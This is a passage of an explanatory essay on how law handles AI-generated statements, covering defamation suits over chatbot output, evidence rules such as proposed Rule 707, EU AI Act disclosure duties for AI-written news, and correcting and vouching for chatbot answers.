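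Walters's case gives little guidance about a reader who believes a chatbot's accusation and acts on it. If a general warning protected the company even then, every company could protect itself with one sentence at the bottom of the screen, and would have less reason to reduce its errors. Later claimants may have better evidence of negligence than Walters did, because testers now publish how often competing models guess instead of declining to answer. A company whose model guesses far more often than its competitors' would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

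Conservative activist Robby Starbuck has got further with a suit over allegedly false statements by Google's AI tools. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google lost its bid to avoid the suit on 24 July 2026. The decision lets the suit continue but doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

Proving actual malice is difficult when no employee wrote or read the statement. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses a theory he calls "sensational" for proving it in Starbuck's case, based on chatbot output that allegedly implicated Google. That output would be weak evidence unless the chatbot had access to information about what Google's staff knew, because a model can make up claims about its maker as easily as about anyone else. A dated complaint would be much better evidence, because a company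 that has been told exactly what its chatbot is getting wrong can hardly say it didn't know if the chatbot keeps repeating it.

A Munich court has held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, after they falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). Google is contesting the ruling, which could affect every company that answers questions with AI if it stands (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

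All of these cases needed a claimant with a personal stake. When three chatbots named a dead man as the current pope, they misinformed their users, but nobody could easily have sued. Lawsuits therefore give companies much more reason to be careful about named people and their own customers than about anything else.

### The witness who can't take the stand

Courts also have to decide whether to admit a chatbot's statements as evidence. Suppose a school's caretaker tells a court, "The plumber said the pipe was made of lead." If a lawyer offers this to prove that the pipe was lead, it is hearsay, a statement made outside the trial and used to prove that what it says is true. The plumber may have misidentified the metal, forgotten which school the pipe was in, expressed himself badly, or lied. If he testifies, he has to swear an oath, the jury can watch him, and the other side's lawyer can cross-examine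 him. US courts therefore exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, such as the one for routine business records.

The US federal rules of evidence define hearsay as a statement by a person, so the definition doesn't cover what a machine produces by itself. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered a map on which Google Earth had automatically placed a marker at a set of GPS coordinates. The marker helped prove that border agents had arrested a man on the US side of the border. The court ruled that the marker was not hearsay because no person had made the statement.

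Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that courtroom safeguards designed for human witnesses leave a gap when the evidence comes from a machine. A machine's output can be false, ambiguous or badly reasoned, just as a person's statement can, but a machine can't meaningfully take an oath, and jurors can't judge its credibility by watching it. Cross-examining the programmer may not help much either, since the programmer may not know why the program produced a particular result. Roth proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as letting the other side examine and test the software before trial and showing the jury where its earlier outputs were inconsistent.

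Chatbots have made the gap more serious. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents an article by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no US evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements. Courts would then exclude them by default and could use the existing exceptions to decide which to admit.

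The federal judges and lawyers who draft the evidence rules have so far preferred another approach. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the hearsay rule applies to statements by people who have since died, even though a court can't cross-examine them either. The better objection to Bellin's proposal is that the exceptions to the hearsay rule were designed for people. One exception admits what a person said in the shock of an event, on the theory that there was no time to invent a lie, but a chatbot can invent a detailed story in seconds.

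### Rule 707

The committee's alternative, a proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would treat AI output like the opinion of an expert witness. US courts admit expert opinions only if they rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. At present, a party can try to avoid that test by presenting the AI's output through a technician who knows how to run the program but not how it works.

UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the original wording, which would have applied the standard for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" but not to basic scientific instruments. During the public comment period, from August 2025 to February 2026, most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to explain it.

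In May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and redrafted it. The new version applies only to AI and requires the party using the evidence to warn the other side and, ordinarily, to provide an expert to explain how the system produced the result reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a court could instead rely on other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has tested the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. Judges could not determine any of this from a single advertised accuracy figure.

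No version of Rule 707 is in force as of December 2026. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body also decided in June not to act on it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI evidence. Meanwhile, judges can use the older rules, which are clearest when a human expert relies on the AI and can answer questions about it.

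The same committee has drafted a rule on deepfakes, fabricated recordings or images that look genuine. A party who calls a recording fake would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to show that the recording is more likely than not authentic. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that a witness's word would not ordinarily be enough to show this, since someone who was there can still be fooled by a good fake. The committee doubts that courts need the rule yet, because only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen anyone challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake.

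### A label or an editor

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required organisations to disclose the use of AI to generate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't ban newsrooms from using AI. The rule also exempts text that people have reviewed or exercised editorial control over, if a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility, meaning that they answer for its publication.

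Guidelines that the European Commission (2026) adopted in July make the exception fairly demanding. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance of the text, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy, or using a second AI system as the reviewer is not enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text. The publisher should also make the name and contact details of whoever is responsible easy to find, so that readers know where to send complaints.

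Under these guidelines, Redazione Zero has to label its stories because its founder accepts responsibility for them without reviewing them. The quality of its AI verifiers doesn't change this. RuntimeWire would have to label the stories that its AI editor publishes alone, if those stories fall under the Act.

Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses the limit is the lower of the two, so an AI-run news site with a turnover of €200,000 can be fined at most €6,000. That may not worry the owner much, especially as outsiders can't easily tell whether an editor checked an article.

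The rule also doesn't cover most chatbot answers. If a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a council decision, the newspaper must label it or have someone review it. If a chatbot gives the same summary to one user who asked for it, the European Commission doesn't count it as published. Under another part of Article 50, the user should know they are talking to an AI system, but no editor has to answer for the summary. The provider of a chatbot that privately gives a million people the same wrong answer therefore has fewer duties under this rule than the owner of a small website that publishes it once.

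### What honesty about AI costs

Publishers have a reason to avoid the AI label. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In all of them, people placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't. Disclosure lowered students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading by about 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by about 20%. The loss persisted when the disclosure was reworded and when it was compulsory. It was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

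Participants lost even more trust when somebody else exposed the use of AI, so concealment preserves more trust than disclosure only if exposure is unlikely. If disclosure reduces readers' trust by 10% and exposure reduces it by 25%, a publisher that cares only about trust will conceal its use of AI whenever it thinks the chance of exposure is below 40%. Many publishers may think so, since AI text is hard to identify with confidence. A fine changes a publisher's decision only if it is large enough and somebody investigates.

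These experiments mostly concerned workplaces and businesses, so the effect on newspapers could be larger or smaller. They also don't show that readers are wrong to trust labelled text less. If nobody has checked an AI-written article, readers should be more careful with it, and a label helps them do that. Labels do harm when a careful publisher and a careless one lose the same amount of trust by disclosing, because the careful one then gains nothing from its extra work. A label such as "AI drafted this article, and Maria Rossi checked it against the laboratory's letter" would give readers more information, though the experiments suggest that better wording alone won't prevent the loss of trust.

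The EU's exception gives publishers another way to avoid the penalty, by paying for a real review. That is a good incentive if regulators can tell real reviews from invented ones. Otherwise, it rewards publishers who only claim that an editor read the text.

### Correcting an answer that has gone

When a newspaper corrects an article online, it can attach a dated note describing the mistake. Later readers will see the note, and anyone who relied on the old version can find out what changed. Newspapers often fail to do this, but readers know what a proper correction looks like and can complain when they don't get one.

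A chatbot's answer usually changes without notice. When Bing dropped the AI summaries that had failed NPR's test, people who had already read them weren't told. There is also no single text to correct, because a chatbot may word its answer differently for each user. The old answer stays unchanged in the user's chat history.

A chatbot company can't make people forget a wrong answer, but it often knows who received it, whereas a newspaper rarely knows who read a false story. Suppose 400 people asked about the school's water before the laboratory corrected its figure from 18 to 24 micrograms. If the company keeps their conversations and records the sources behind each answer, it could find the answers that relied on the laboratory's old letter and add a dated correction to each.

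Many users would dislike a company searching their conversations, even to send them corrections, and some delete their histories. A small mistake about a film star's age also doesn't justify sending 400 correction messages. But a company could ask users in advance whether they want corrections, and send them only for errors involving health, safety, money or accusations against people. It could also publish a dated list of the errors it has fixed, which would not require searching anyone's conversations.

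### Standing behind what nobody has read

Requiring a named person to stand behind every AI statement works well if that person has time to check each one. RuntimeWire publishes about 21 stories a day. One editor could spend ten minutes reading each story and finish in three and a half hours. But if checking a story properly takes two hours, a day's stories would take 42 hours, more than one editor could do in a day. Nobody could check a chatbot's millions of answers this way.

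If the editor checks 300 statements chosen at random and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the system's statements are false. But if the system has produced 10,000 statements, nearly 100 of them could still be false. She doesn't know which, so she can vouch for the overall error rate but not for any particular statement she hasn't checked.

She or her company can still agree to pay for the errors. Newspaper owners already accept liability for articles they haven't read, and manufacturers for products they haven't individually tested. This gives an injured person someone to sue and the company a reason to improve its checks. But if the company finds it cheaper to pay for errors than to prevent them, accepting liability doesn't make any particular statement more likely to be true.

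The arrangement can also be unfair to the person whose name is on the work. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. An employee who has to approve 500 AI-written articles a day is in that position. The company should answer for those articles, because it decided how many to produce and how long the employee could spend on each.

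A publisher could choose which stories to check by how much harm a mistake would do. If three of the day's 21 stories accuse a named person of wrongdoing, an editor can check those three in six hours and put her name to them. The publisher can label the other 18 as unchecked and include an address for complaints and the name of the company that will pay if they are wrong.
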